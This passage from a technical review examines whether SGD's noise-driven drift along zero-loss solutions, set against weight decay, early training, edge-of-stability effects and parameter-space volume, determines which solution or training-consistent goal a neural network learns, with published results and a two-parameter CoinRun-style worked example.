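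The 48% solution itself came from 1,000 passes of minibatch SGD on the true labels, at a learning rate of 0.01. But the runs with flipped labels used higher rates, and Damian and colleagues report no run that raised the rate without flipping labels. A sharp solution can become unstable when the learning rate rises, so the higher rates may account for some of the escape.

Flipping this many labels is also not standard practice. In a two-class problem, flips at this rate have a variance of 0.16. By the earlier estimate for a classifier whose output favours the correct class by 5, minibatch noise alone would cause drift more than 3,000 times slower than the flips do. Drift that takes 1,000 passes with the flips would take millions of passes without them.

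### How plain SGD ends at a bad solution

The method for producing the second start comes from Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They copied each training image several times, set a random 10% of the pixels in each copy to zero, gave every copy a random label, and trained the network to memorise them. They then trained it on the true labels using SGD without momentum, weight decay or data augmentation.

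A ResNet-18 prepared in this way fitted all the CIFAR-10 training images but had a test accuracy of only 56.0%, compared with 84.8% from a random start. On CIFAR-100, some networks lost as much as 40 percentage points of accuracy. Plain SGD also moved the parameters a shorter distance after training on random labels, 0.21 times the length of the final parameter vector compared with 0.95 times from a random start. SGD apparently changed the memorising network only enough to fit the true labels.

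Adding standard training methods undid most or all of the damage:

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had assumed, and that SGD's bias towards simple functions is too weak to overcome a bad starting point. The distances the networks moved support this. With all three additions, the network moved 12.4 times the length of its final parameter vector, so that vector must have shrunk by a factor of at least 11 during training, and weight decay is the obvious cause.

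The result for momentum is harder to interpret, since momentum is not usually considered a regulariser. It may have helped as a larger learning rate would, by making the minibatch noise last longer. The table therefore doesn't rule out a role for noise before the network fits its data, but it does show that a network can escape a very bad starting point without label noise.

### Training with the noise removed

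If minibatch noise were essential for finding good solutions, full-batch training should do worse however carefully one tunes it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by computing every gradient over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. With the settings they used for SGD, full-batch training was about 20 percentage points worse, but they closed the gap in stages:

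| Training of a ResNet-18 | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, more steps and a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The first full-batch run made as many passes through the data as SGD but took only one step per pass. Training for longer and clipping the gradient, which limits its length, closed 18.4 points of the 20.3-point gap. Most of the apparent advantage of small batches therefore came from optimisation problems in full-batch training, which had taken too few steps and had been unstable.

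In the last stage, which bears more directly on the drift, Geiping and colleagues added a penalty on the mean squared batch gradient to the loss, computed over fixed blocks of 32 images. The same penalty appears in the function that Xu and colleagues assume SGD minimises. Adding the penalty and doubling the learning rate together reduced the error from 6.15% to 4.32%, or by about 30%. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly reduced accuracy. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD had no significant effect, which suggests that SGD already has much the same bias.

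Simple random noise did not work as well. Adding noise of fixed size to the full-batch gradients lowered accuracy to 61.4%, and multiplying the gradients by random factors raised it only to 79.3%. These results agree with the theory, in which the effect of noise depends on its structure.

These runs still used random data augmentation. To remove that source of noise, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered versions of each image in advance and trained on this fixed set. Full-batch training, which now involved no randomness after initialization, reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

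Minibatch noise is therefore one of several ways to reach high accuracy. But the penalty imitates an average effect of the noise, so its success is not evidence that this effect is unimportant. Like minibatch noise, the penalty vanishes when every batch gradient is zero, so it can influence which perfect fit the network approaches but cannot move the network from one perfect fit to another. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean the two methods learned the same function.

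The result held for ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, which all did slightly better with the modified full-batch training than with SGD. VGG-16 did about half a point worse. According to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Novack and colleagues (2022) likewise found that penalising the gradient norm can recover small-batch accuracy when the batches are large.

### Training that sees each example once

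Large language models mostly learn from text that they see once, whereas the experiments above repeat the same images hundreds of times. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues compared the two situations in *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with about five million images. They also trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text. For ImageNet, they trained an image classifier for ten passes with augmentation, to approximate seeing each image once.

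When the networks trained repeatedly on small subsets, small batches eventually gave a lower test loss than large ones. In single-pass training this advantage disappeared. After the same number of steps, the runs with larger batches always had the lower loss. (Larger batches also use more examples per step. For a given number of examples, small batches were still more efficient.)

Larger batches could do better either because they lead to a different, better solution or because small batches follow the same path with more jitter. Vyas and colleagues distinguished these explanations by changing the batch size partway through training. For GPT-2-small, they raised it from 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through. The loss fell sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches throughout, apart from a shift in time. When they switched from large to small batches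 instead, the loss rose and then followed the small-batch curve.

Networks with similar losses can compute different functions, so they also compared predictions. For each test input, they took half the sum of the absolute differences between two networks' predicted probabilities, called the *total variation distance*, and averaged it over the test data. Soon after a network switched to large batches, its distance from a network trained with large batches throughout became nearly the same as the distance between two networks trained that way with different random seeds. They obtained the same result on CIFAR-5m when all runs started from the same initial parameters.

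This is good evidence that the noise had no lasting effect on typical predictions. It is weaker evidence about unusual inputs, because the test data resembled the training data. The fine-tuned copies of BERT described earlier behaved alike on ordinary sentences but differently on unusual ones.

The runs were also short compared with the time scale of the drift. The GPT-2 runs lasted about 4,800 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0006. At that learning rate, the natural time scale of the drift, $\eta^{-2}$, is about 2.8 million steps, although unknown constants could make the real time much shorter or longer. Vyas and colleagues also prove that for a quadratic loss the noisy path equals the noiseless one on average, but this result does not apply to the drift, which requires curvature that changes from place to place.

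### When the loss cannot reach zero

The zero-loss theory applies poorly to single-pass training, because it assumes that the network keeps fitting a fixed set of examples as it drifts. Each batch instead contains examples that the network has not yet had to fit, and training never returns to earlier examples to maintain the fit. With text, there is also no zero-loss solution to drift along, because different words can often follow the same passage and even a perfect model of the language would have a positive loss.

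The theory can still apply to another set, made up of all parameter settings that predict the true probability of every word. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, proved that minibatch SGD favours flatter solutions within this set, without any added label noise. Write $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct word. The loss on one example is $-\log p_\theta$, and the Hessian of the average loss is

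$$H=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log p_\theta\,\nabla\log p_\theta^\top\big]-\mathbb E\left[\frac{\nabla^2p_\theta}{p_\theta}\right].$$

If the model's probabilities are exactly right, averaging the second term over all possible words gives the second derivative of their total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. The first term is the covariance of the gradient noise when each step uses one example, so the noise covariance equals the Hessian, as it does under label noise with $\sigma=1$. This remains true when some words are much easier to predict than others, so in this ideal state, unequal noise would not make the model sharper in the way Xu and colleagues suggest.

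To approach this state, Liu and colleagues generated text from simple artificial grammars and other sources with known probabilities. They trained transformers on it for more than 30,000 steps and tested how useful the models' internal features were for other tasks. Models with 41 million and 235 million parameters kept improving on these tasks after the pretraining loss levelled off. Among models with the same loss, the flatter ones did better.

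These findings are compatible with those of Vyas and colleagues, who compared output probabilities. Two models can predict the same words but represent the text differently internally, and the difference may matter only after further training. But Liu and colleagues used AdamW, so weight decay could also have moved the models after the loss levelled off. They add that training to this point on real large-scale text required too much computation at the time.

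### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of larger models have measured sharpness in several ways, with different results. None of the studies below isolates the drift by varying the noise while a network continues to fit its training data exactly.

*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the loss surface along the direction of the training steps becomes significantly flatter once a language model's improvement slows down. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measures sharpness by how much a model's predictions change after a random change to its parameters, and reports that it rose during the pretraining of five language models. The paper attributes the rise to the falling learning rate, since a lower rate raises the stability limit $2/\eta$ and allows sharper solutions. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates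 Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), sharpness in the direction of later fine-tuning also grew as models trained on more text. Among models trained on 192 billion tokens (words or parts of words), those with a higher peak learning rate were flatter in that direction.

These results need not conflict, because a surface can become flatter in one direction and steeper in another. But they suggest that the learning-rate schedule strongly influences sharpness, which makes it hard to attribute a change in sharpness to drift.

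*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) comes closer to testing what happens after convergence. Lowering the learning rate or momentum, or enlarging the batches, usually let sharpness rise to a higher level. At intermediate batch sizes, sharpness stayed close to its previous course because the network had already effectively converged. We would expect this if the weights stop moving in ordinary minibatch training once the gradients have nearly vanished.

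*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) compared trained transformers with one whose parameters the researchers had set by hand to solve the same tasks. The trained transformers had a significantly lower Hessian trace, so training can produce flatter solutions than design by hand. The comparison doesn't show whether they became flatter before or after fitting the data.

The clearest recent example of a language model that kept changing after near-perfect training performance comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single mathematics problem, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on that problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4 percentage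 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, the average score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

This is probably not drift along a zero-loss set. The method reinforces answers that score better than the average of a group of eight, so the reward gives no gradient when all eight are correct. Occasional wrong answers still produce a gradient. Two other terms in the loss, one that encourages varied answers and one that keeps the model close to its original version, also act when every answer is correct. Wang and colleagues found that the reward term produced most of the improvement. According to *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), most of the reported gains from training on one example come from correcting the format of the answers, not from better reasoning.

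## What else selects among solutions that fit the data?

At least four other factors help determine which zero-loss solution a network reaches. Its starting parameters and early training can restrict it to one region of the zero-loss set before the drift begins. Weight decay and large learning rates can move it along the set even without noise. If some functions occupy far more of parameter space than others, almost any method of fitting the data will tend to find those functions.

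### The choice made early in training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested how far into training SGD can still move between valleys of low loss. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and, at many points during the run, branched off a copy and trained it with full-batch gradient descent. Without minibatch noise, each copy descended to the bottom of the valley it was in. Copies that branched off early ended at sharper solutions with higher test loss than later copies.

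They then compared the test images that each finished copy got wrong. Copies taken after a certain time in the run, which they call the freezing time, all made nearly the same mistakes. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly. So the network had usually settled on a valley before the zero-loss theorems could apply.

Networks trained with stronger noise, meaning a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size, froze later and ended at flatter solutions on average. The experiment covered learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with time measured as steps times learning rate. Test accuracy varied only weakly, so the experiment gives stronger evidence about which valley SGD reaches than about whether that valley is better.

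Yang and colleagues explain the result with a model of two equally deep valleys, separated by a ridge that rises as training proceeds. Noise proportional to the Hessian is weaker in the flatter valley, so the network leaves that valley less often. If one valley had half the curvature of the other and the noise were equally strong in both, the network would spend two thirds of its time in the flatter one. With noise proportional to the Hessian, and a ridge twice as high as the noise level (the effective temperature) in the sharper valley, their formula gives 91%. Doubling the noise at that moment lowers the figure to 82%, because the network escapes from the flatter valley more easily. But stronger noise also keeps the network moving between valleys for longer, until the ridge is higher even relative to the stronger noise. In their model this second effect is larger, so stronger noise makes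 the network more likely to end up in the flatter valley.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured when during training larger networks become committed to one region of solutions. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different batch order and data augmentation. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If it rose by less than two percentage points, they counted the copies as having reached the same region.

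| Network and data | Shared training needed to reach the same region |
|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST | None |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 on ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 20% |

These figures use the error on test images. On training images, the Inception-v3 copies never met the criterion within the range that Frankle and colleagues tested. They also gave the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies a full-length training run after the split. This made no difference, so the copies that split later did not agree merely because they had less time to diverge.

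The early divergence also has causes other than noise. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a ResNet-20 on the same batches after changing a single weight in one of them. When they made the change at the start of training, a loss barrier reliably separated the finished networks. When they made it just 0.5% of the way through, the barriers were much lower. Reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other did not remove the barriers, which suggests that the two networks had learned different functions.

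Long pretraining does not always make the outcome of fine-tuning more predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT on five language tasks, and on two of them the version with the most pretraining was the most sensitive to small changes.

### Can the drift leave the chosen region?

A curved path of low loss usually connects two trained networks, so a barrier on the straight line between them need not stop the drift. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that rising curvature is an obstacle on such paths. They connected separately trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured the Hessian of the loss along these paths. The loss stayed low, often lower than at the ends, but the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue both rose sharply away from the ends.

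They then placed a network partway along a path and trained it with SGD, moving it back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. The network drifted towards the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly in that direction. It drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if noise caused the drift. This is the familiar drift towards lower curvature, but here it keeps the network in the region it reached early in training.

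This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The algorithm searched for paths with low loss, not low curvature, so flatter paths may exist. When Di Carlo and colleagues let SGD leave the path, it moved in other directions. Their networks also used weight decay and cross-entropy loss, so the paths had low loss but did not follow an exact zero-loss set.

If these barriers exist in general, the drift can select only among the solutions within one region. Which solution it reaches may still matter, because networks connected by a straight line of low loss can make different predictions on individual examples.

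### Weight decay and grokking

Weight decay, like the drift, can keep changing a network long after it fits its training data. It is the leading explanation for *grokking*, a delayed improvement on new data. Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022, in a small transformer trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network quickly fitted its training sums, but its accuracy on other sums stayed low until much later, when it rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

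Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, worked out what happens when weight decay is very small. They studied gradient flow on $L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. The parameters first follow almost the same path as they would without decay and reach a surface of minima. After a time of order $1/\lambda$, they start to move noticeably along it. If one unit of time is $1/\lambda$, this slow movement follows

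$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla_T\,\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The equation involves no randomness and has the same form as the limiting flow for label noise, with the squared length of the parameter vector in place of the sharpness.

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, independently reached a very similar result and illustrated it with the model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, trained only on the sum $1+1=2$. Starting from the weights $(-1,1)$, the model gets close to $(0,2)$ in about ten steps, which fits the example but ignores the first number. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights to $(1,1)$, the smallest pair that fits, and the model can then add any two numbers. If the true rule had been $2x_2$, the same movement would have made a correct model wrong. Boursier and colleagues likewise note that their theorem does not by itself imply better performance on test data.

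Musat also trained small two-layer ReLU networks on modular addition and compared each parameter update with the direction that would shrink the weights fastest without leaving the zero-loss set. The two matched most closely during the delayed improvement.

According to Boursier and colleagues, classifiers can also grok without weight decay, although later and less sharply than with it. Their theorem does not cover classifiers that can separate the training data perfectly, because the parameters of such networks grow without limit when there is no weight decay. They know of no case of grokking in regression without weight decay. However, label noise caused a similar delay in the matrix-recovery experiment of Blanc and colleagues.

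Weight decay and label noise can be hard to tell apart. In the four-parameter model with the single training input $(1,1)$, the sharpness equals the squared length of the parameter vector, so both mechanisms move the network along the same path. With the training input $(1,2)$ and label 1, their effects differ. The sharpness is lowest when the network uses only the first input, but the parameter vector is shortest when the network uses only the second, with a squared length of 1 instead of 2. In Musat's linear model, the sharpness is the same everywhere, so label noise would leave the weights near $(0,2)$.

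In the two-parameter example with $\eta=0.05$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, weight decay shrinks the imbalance faster than label noise does unless $\sigma$ exceeds 0.14. At $\sigma=0.007$, the earlier estimate for minibatch noise in a confident classifier, weight decay would act about 400 times faster than the noise. If the comparison carries over to large networks, a slow change after an ordinary network has fitted its data is more likely to come from weight decay than from noise. Turning weight decay off would not fully isolate its effect, because weight decay can also keep minibatch noise from dying out.

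### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues reported in 2021 that full-batch training of neural networks typically raises the largest Hessian eigenvalue to about the stability limit, $2/\eta$, and then holds it there, while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. They called this state the *edge of stability*.

The straight valley that illustrated the label-noise drift also shows what keeps training from diverging. If the valley's curvature $h$ is above $2/\eta$, each step multiplies the displacement from the floor by $1-\eta h$, so the network jumps from side to side and lands further away each time. As with label noise, displacement to either side pushes the network towards lower curvature. Once $h$ falls below $2/\eta$, the oscillation dies out and the drift along the valley stops. This feedback, called *self-stabilisation*, needs no noise because the oscillation itself supplies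 the displacement.

In the two-parameter example with $\eta=0.05$, the sharpness limit is 40. Suppose training starts at $u=6.5$, where the sharpness is about 42.3, with an error of 0.01 in $uv$ and no label noise. The error grows by 11% per step at first, peaks at about 1.7 and then decays. The sharpness falls to roughly 37.5 within about 100 steps and stays there. With label noise, it would keep falling towards 2.

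A large learning rate can therefore rule out the sharpest solutions, but it does not keep moving the network along the zero-loss set once the network is stable. Close to the stability limit, label noise also acts mainly on the largest eigenvalue, so measuring that eigenvalue cannot show which mechanism is responsible. A full-batch run from the same parameters at the same learning rate can distinguish them, because self-stabilisation would still occur.

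### Would a random search find the same functions?

The *volume hypothesis* of Chiang and colleagues (2022) holds that, among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that generalise poorly. If so, most methods of finding a perfect fit would find one that generalises well, and the architecture would matter more than SGD.

Redundant parameters can make some functions occupy much more of parameter space than others. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each either 1 or $-1$. If fixing 20 of them determines the function regardless of the other weights, that function occupies at least $2^{-20}$ of parameter space, or about one part in a million. A function that requires particular values for 500 weights may occupy only $2^{-500}$. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) shows that a typical network that fits the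 training data perfectly will generalise if a narrow network could have produced the labels.

The direct test is *guess and check*, drawing random parameters until a network happens to fit every training example. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports that Chiang and colleagues found that networks chosen this way generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent on very simple tasks. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with different initialisation and loss normalisation in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) and found that SGD did better. They used at most 32 training examples because the number of guesses needed soon becomes impractical as the training set grows.

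Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 examples with a sampling method from physics, the Wang-Landau algorithm. It estimates how many networks there are at each combination of training and test accuracy, by steering a random walk away from combinations it has already visited often. All weights were 1 or $-1$. For the smallest of three architectures on MNIST, the test accuracies were:

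| Training images | Typical perfect fit | Full-batch training | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of gradient-based training generally shrank as the data grew. Pakman and colleagues think this explains why *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), an earlier study with much more data, found that typical perfect fits often matched or beat SGD. But with 600 images, full-batch training was still 5 to 14 percentage points ahead of a typical perfect fit across the three architectures and two datasets.

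Minibatch noise does not explain that lead, because full-batch training had a higher average test accuracy than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Some other feature of gradient-based training must therefore favour solutions that generalize well in these networks, at least with so little data. The result is not direct evidence about the drift, though, because weights restricted to 1 and $-1$ have no continuous zero-loss set to drift along.

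The importance of volume also depends on the architecture. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied low-rank matrix recovery in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* They proved that as the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing random weights and ignoring the data. But as linear networks with suitably normalised weights get deeper, guess and check approaches perfect recovery. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well in both cases.

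### The Bayesian account

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability, the *posterior*, to every parameter setting rather than picking one perfect fit. The posterior depends on a prior and on how well the setting explains the data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues estimated how often SGD found particular functions and compared these frequencies with the functions' posterior probabilities. The two correlated closely, and the paper concludes that SGD is not the primary source of the bias towards simple functions. This is good evidence that volume matters, but the optimiser could still cause smaller differences, which the paper also discusses.

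Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* describes the posterior for models with flat directions. It measures flatness by how fast the region where the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum shrinks as $\epsilon$ decreases. If the region's volume is roughly $\epsilon^c$, then $c$ is the *learning coefficient*. A valley with the profile $s^2$ has $c=\tfrac12$, and one with the profile $s^4$ has $c=\tfrac14$. At $\epsilon=0.0001$, the region is 0.02 wide in the first valley and 0.2 wide in the second.

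According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the posterior concentrates around the optimal parameters with the smallest learning coefficient $c$ as the number of examples $n$ grows, and the expected error on new data is about $c/n$. The survey adds that this theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD.

SGD would sample from a posterior if its noise had the right form. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses this connection, but assumes that the noise covariance changes slowly with the parameters. This assumption describes minibatch noise poorly near a perfect fit, where the noise disappears. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses training with added random noise and finds a pull towards regions of the zero-loss set with more flat directions. The pull becomes extremely strong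 close to those regions.

In the limiting equation of Li and colleagues, which solutions are selected depends on the kind of noise. Under isotropic noise, the long-run density along the zero-loss set, if such a density exists, is proportional to $|H|_+^{-1/2}$. The volume of the low-loss region around each point is proportional to the same quantity, so isotropic noise selects by volume. The limiting flow under label noise has no random part, and it takes the network to a point where the sharpness has zero slope along the set, even if most of the volume lies elsewhere.

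The online essay *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* gives two examples with two parameters and noisy labels. In each, a line of minima leads to an even flatter point. When the loss rose quadratically on either side of the line, SGD zigzagged along it to the flattest point, where the posterior also concentrated. This is another case of label-noise drift. When the loss rose more slowly than quadratically, both the gradient and its noise vanished on the line, so SGD stopped there even though no barrier blocked its path. The posterior still concentrated around the flattest point as the amount of data increased.

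Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model SGD late in training as diffusion through a porous material. They argue that, for reasonable settings, it approaches a modified posterior that accounts for which nearby regions SGD can reach. Volume would then matter within a region, while early training would determine which region SGD ends up in.

### Telling the five apart

An experiment can separate the drift from the other influences by starting with a network that already fits its data and changing one factor at a time. In the table, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay.

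| Influence | What it needs | When it acts | What it favours | Experiment that tells it from the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-driven drift | Noise that persists at a perfect fit | After the fit, over about $1/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$ steps for label noise | Low sharpness, if the label noise is equal across outputs | For the drift itself: continue copies of one fitted network with and without label noise |
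| Starting point and early training | Sensitivity to the starting parameters and to early noise | Mostly before the fit; within the first 1.5–20% of training in the larger image classifiers | One region of low loss, often a flatter one if the noise is strong | Add noise only after the network has settled in a region; early training cannot explain what changes next |
| Weight decay | A nonzero decay term, but no noise | After the fit, over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps | Small parameters | Use data for which the smallest parameters and the lowest sharpness give different functions |
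| Edge of stability | A largest Hessian eigenvalue above $2/\eta$, but no noise | Whenever training crosses that limit | A largest eigenvalue near or just below $2/\eta$ | Run full-batch gradient descent from the same parameters at the same learning rate |
| Volume | Large differences in how much of parameter space each function occupies | At no particular time | Functions that many parameter settings compute | Make the label noise unequal across outputs; this can redirect the drift but leaves the volumes unchanged |

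## Does the drift decide which training-consistent goal a network ends up with?

The drift can decide this in a small model, but there is little evidence that it does so in ordinary networks. For the drift to settle the matter in a predictable way, six conditions must hold together:

1. At least two different goals fit the training data exactly.
2. Noise keeps acting after the network fits the data.
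3. Training then continues for on the order of $\eta^{-2}$ steps.
4. A path of zero loss connects the goals.
5. The implicit regulariser is lower for one goal than for the other.
6. It favours the same goal reliably, whatever the details of the network and its training.

### A network that switches from one feature to the other

A network with two parameters can meet the first five conditions. (What follows is an illustrative calculation, not a published experiment.) Let

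$$f=z_1u_1^2+z_2u_2^2,$$

where the input $z_1$ is 1 or $-1$, the label equals $z_1$, and $z_2=2z_1$ throughout training. In the CoinRun reading, $z_1$ might give the direction of the coin and $z_2$ the direction of the end of the level, as a signal twice as strong. The network fits every example whenever $u_1^2+2u_2^2=1$, so it can rely on either input or on any mixture of the two.

Both parameters start at 0.01, and the loss is $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. With $r=f-y$, one training step multiplies $u_1$ by $1-2\eta r$ and $u_2$ by $1-4\eta r$. At first the output is too small, so $r$ is negative and both parameters grow, $u_2$ at twice the percentage rate of $u_1$. With $\eta=0.01$, gradient descent fits the data in fewer than 200 steps. The weights $u_1^2$ and $u_2^2$ are then about 0.007 and 0.497, and $z_2$ supplies more than 99% of the output.

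Label noise slowly reverses this. One step multiplies the ratio $u_1^2/u_2$ by

$$\frac{(1-2\eta r)^2}{1-4\eta r}\approx 1+4\eta^2r^2 .$$

The first-order terms cancel, so errors of either sign raise the ratio. With a noise variance of 0.25, the average factor is about 1.0001. The ratio starts at 0.01 and equals 1 when each input supplies half the output. At 0.01% growth per step, that hundredfold increase takes about 46,000 steps. After about 60,000 steps, $z_1$ supplies 90% of the output.

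The limiting flow of Li and colleagues gives the same numbers. The sharpness is $4(u_1^2+4u_2^2)$, which falls from about 8 to 4 as the network shifts from using $z_2$ to using $z_1$. The training outputs stay correct, apart from jitter, but on the test input $z_1=1$, $z_2=-2$, where the two signals disagree, the output goes from about $-1$ to 1.

The drift favours the fainter signal, whichever one the designers intended. It corrects a network that had learned to run to the end of the level if the coin is the fainter signal, but makes a coin-seeking network ignore coins if the coin is the stronger one.

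The strength of the effect depends on how much the signals differ. If $z_2$ were only 10% larger than $z_1$, gradient descent would leave 29% of the output on $z_1$, and the drift would take about 290,000 steps to raise that share to 90%. If the signals were equal, label noise would not change the mixture.

### The same start with other influences

Suppose several copies of the fitted network continue training, each under a different influence. The regularisers derived earlier predict where each copy goes:

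| Influence after the fit | What it reduces | Final share of the output from $z_1$ | Output when the signals disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minibatch noise alone | Nothing | 0.7% | $-0.99$ |
| Label noise with SGD | $u_1^2+4u_2^2$ | 100% | 1 |
| Label noise with Adam | $\lvert u_1\rvert+2\lvert u_2\rvert$ | 0% | $-1$ |
| Weak weight decay | $u_1^2+u_2^2$ | 0% | $-1$ |
| Weak dropout | $u_1^4+4u_2^4$ | 50% | 0 |

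Adam's regulariser is highest when $z_1$ supplies a third of the output and falls on either side. In this network, $z_1$ starts below a third, so Adam pushes the network the rest of the way to $z_2$, provided its running averages keep up with the drift. The drift can therefore carry a network from one goal to another only if they are connected by a zero-loss path along which the regulariser falls all the way.

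Weight decay opposes label noise in this network, because the strong signal needs smaller parameters to produce the same output. Decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies $u_1^2/u_2$ by about $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, so the noise has the larger effect only if $4\eta\sigma^2>\lambda$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, this requires a noise level $\sigma$ above 0.11, far more than the 0.007 estimated earlier for minibatch noise in a confident classifier.

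These predictions cover only one kind of network and one pair of signals, but SGD and Adam lead to opposite goals from the same data and the same fitted parameters. This counts strongly against the sixth condition.

### How often the other conditions hold

Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun shows that two goals can agree throughout training, but a single exception breaks perfect agreement. In the two-parameter network, one example with $z_2=-2z_1$ would leave only one perfect fit, the one that uses $z_1$ alone. Larger networks can also fit the data by following the misleading signal in general and memorising the exceptions.

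Quintin Pope describes such a case in a review of 16 papers on the biases of neural network training. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, networks learned a simple feature that classified the data imperfectly and memorised the remaining examples, although a slightly more complex feature would have classified everything correctly. Pope continued the training for 2.5 million steps with weight decay and saw no sudden switch to the better feature. Long training alone therefore does not guarantee that a network will change the rule it has learned, though this experiment did not test label noise.

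Once the network fits the training data, any remaining noise usually has to come from something other than minibatch sampling, such as noisy labels, dropout or residual error. The number of steps the drift needs is another obstacle. In the two-parameter example, dividing both the learning rate and $\sigma$ by ten would raise the time to an even split from 46,000 steps to 460 million.

The landscape theorems make a connecting path plausible for very wide networks, and Lubana and colleagues found low-loss paths between networks that used different cues. Without such a path, SGD with a small learning rate would need far too many steps to get from one solution to the other. Li and colleagues note that the number of steps needed to jump between basins should generally grow at least as fast as $e^{1/\eta}$. Ignoring constants, this is about $10^{43}$ steps at $\eta=0.01$, while the drift along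 a connected set takes on the order of 10,000 steps.

Yang and colleagues found that larger learning rates give SGD more time to move between valleys early in training. This movement can determine which goal the network ends up with, but it is a different process from drift along the set of zero-loss solutions.

### A goal has no sharpness of its own

Sharpness depends on how a network computes a function as well as on which function it computes. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied a case in which noise changes the parameters substantially while the function stays the same. Their network has two layers,

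$$f(x)=(I+W_2)(I+W_1)x,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. They trained it to output its own input, with noise added to every label. Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the task. So does any invertible first layer, if the second layer undoes it. All these solutions have the same average loss, although it is not zero, because each step uses fresh noisy examples that no network could fit.

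SGD reached this set of solutions and then drifted along it. With equal noise in every output, the first layer ended close to a rotation or reflection of the input, which the second layer reversed. With unequal noise, the first layer stretched each direction in proportion to the fourth root of its noise variance, so a direction with 16 times the noise variance of another was stretched twice as much. Weight decay brought the stretch factors closer to 1 but did not remove the stretching. The noise had a large and reproducible effect on the weights, but the network behaved the same way before and after the drift.

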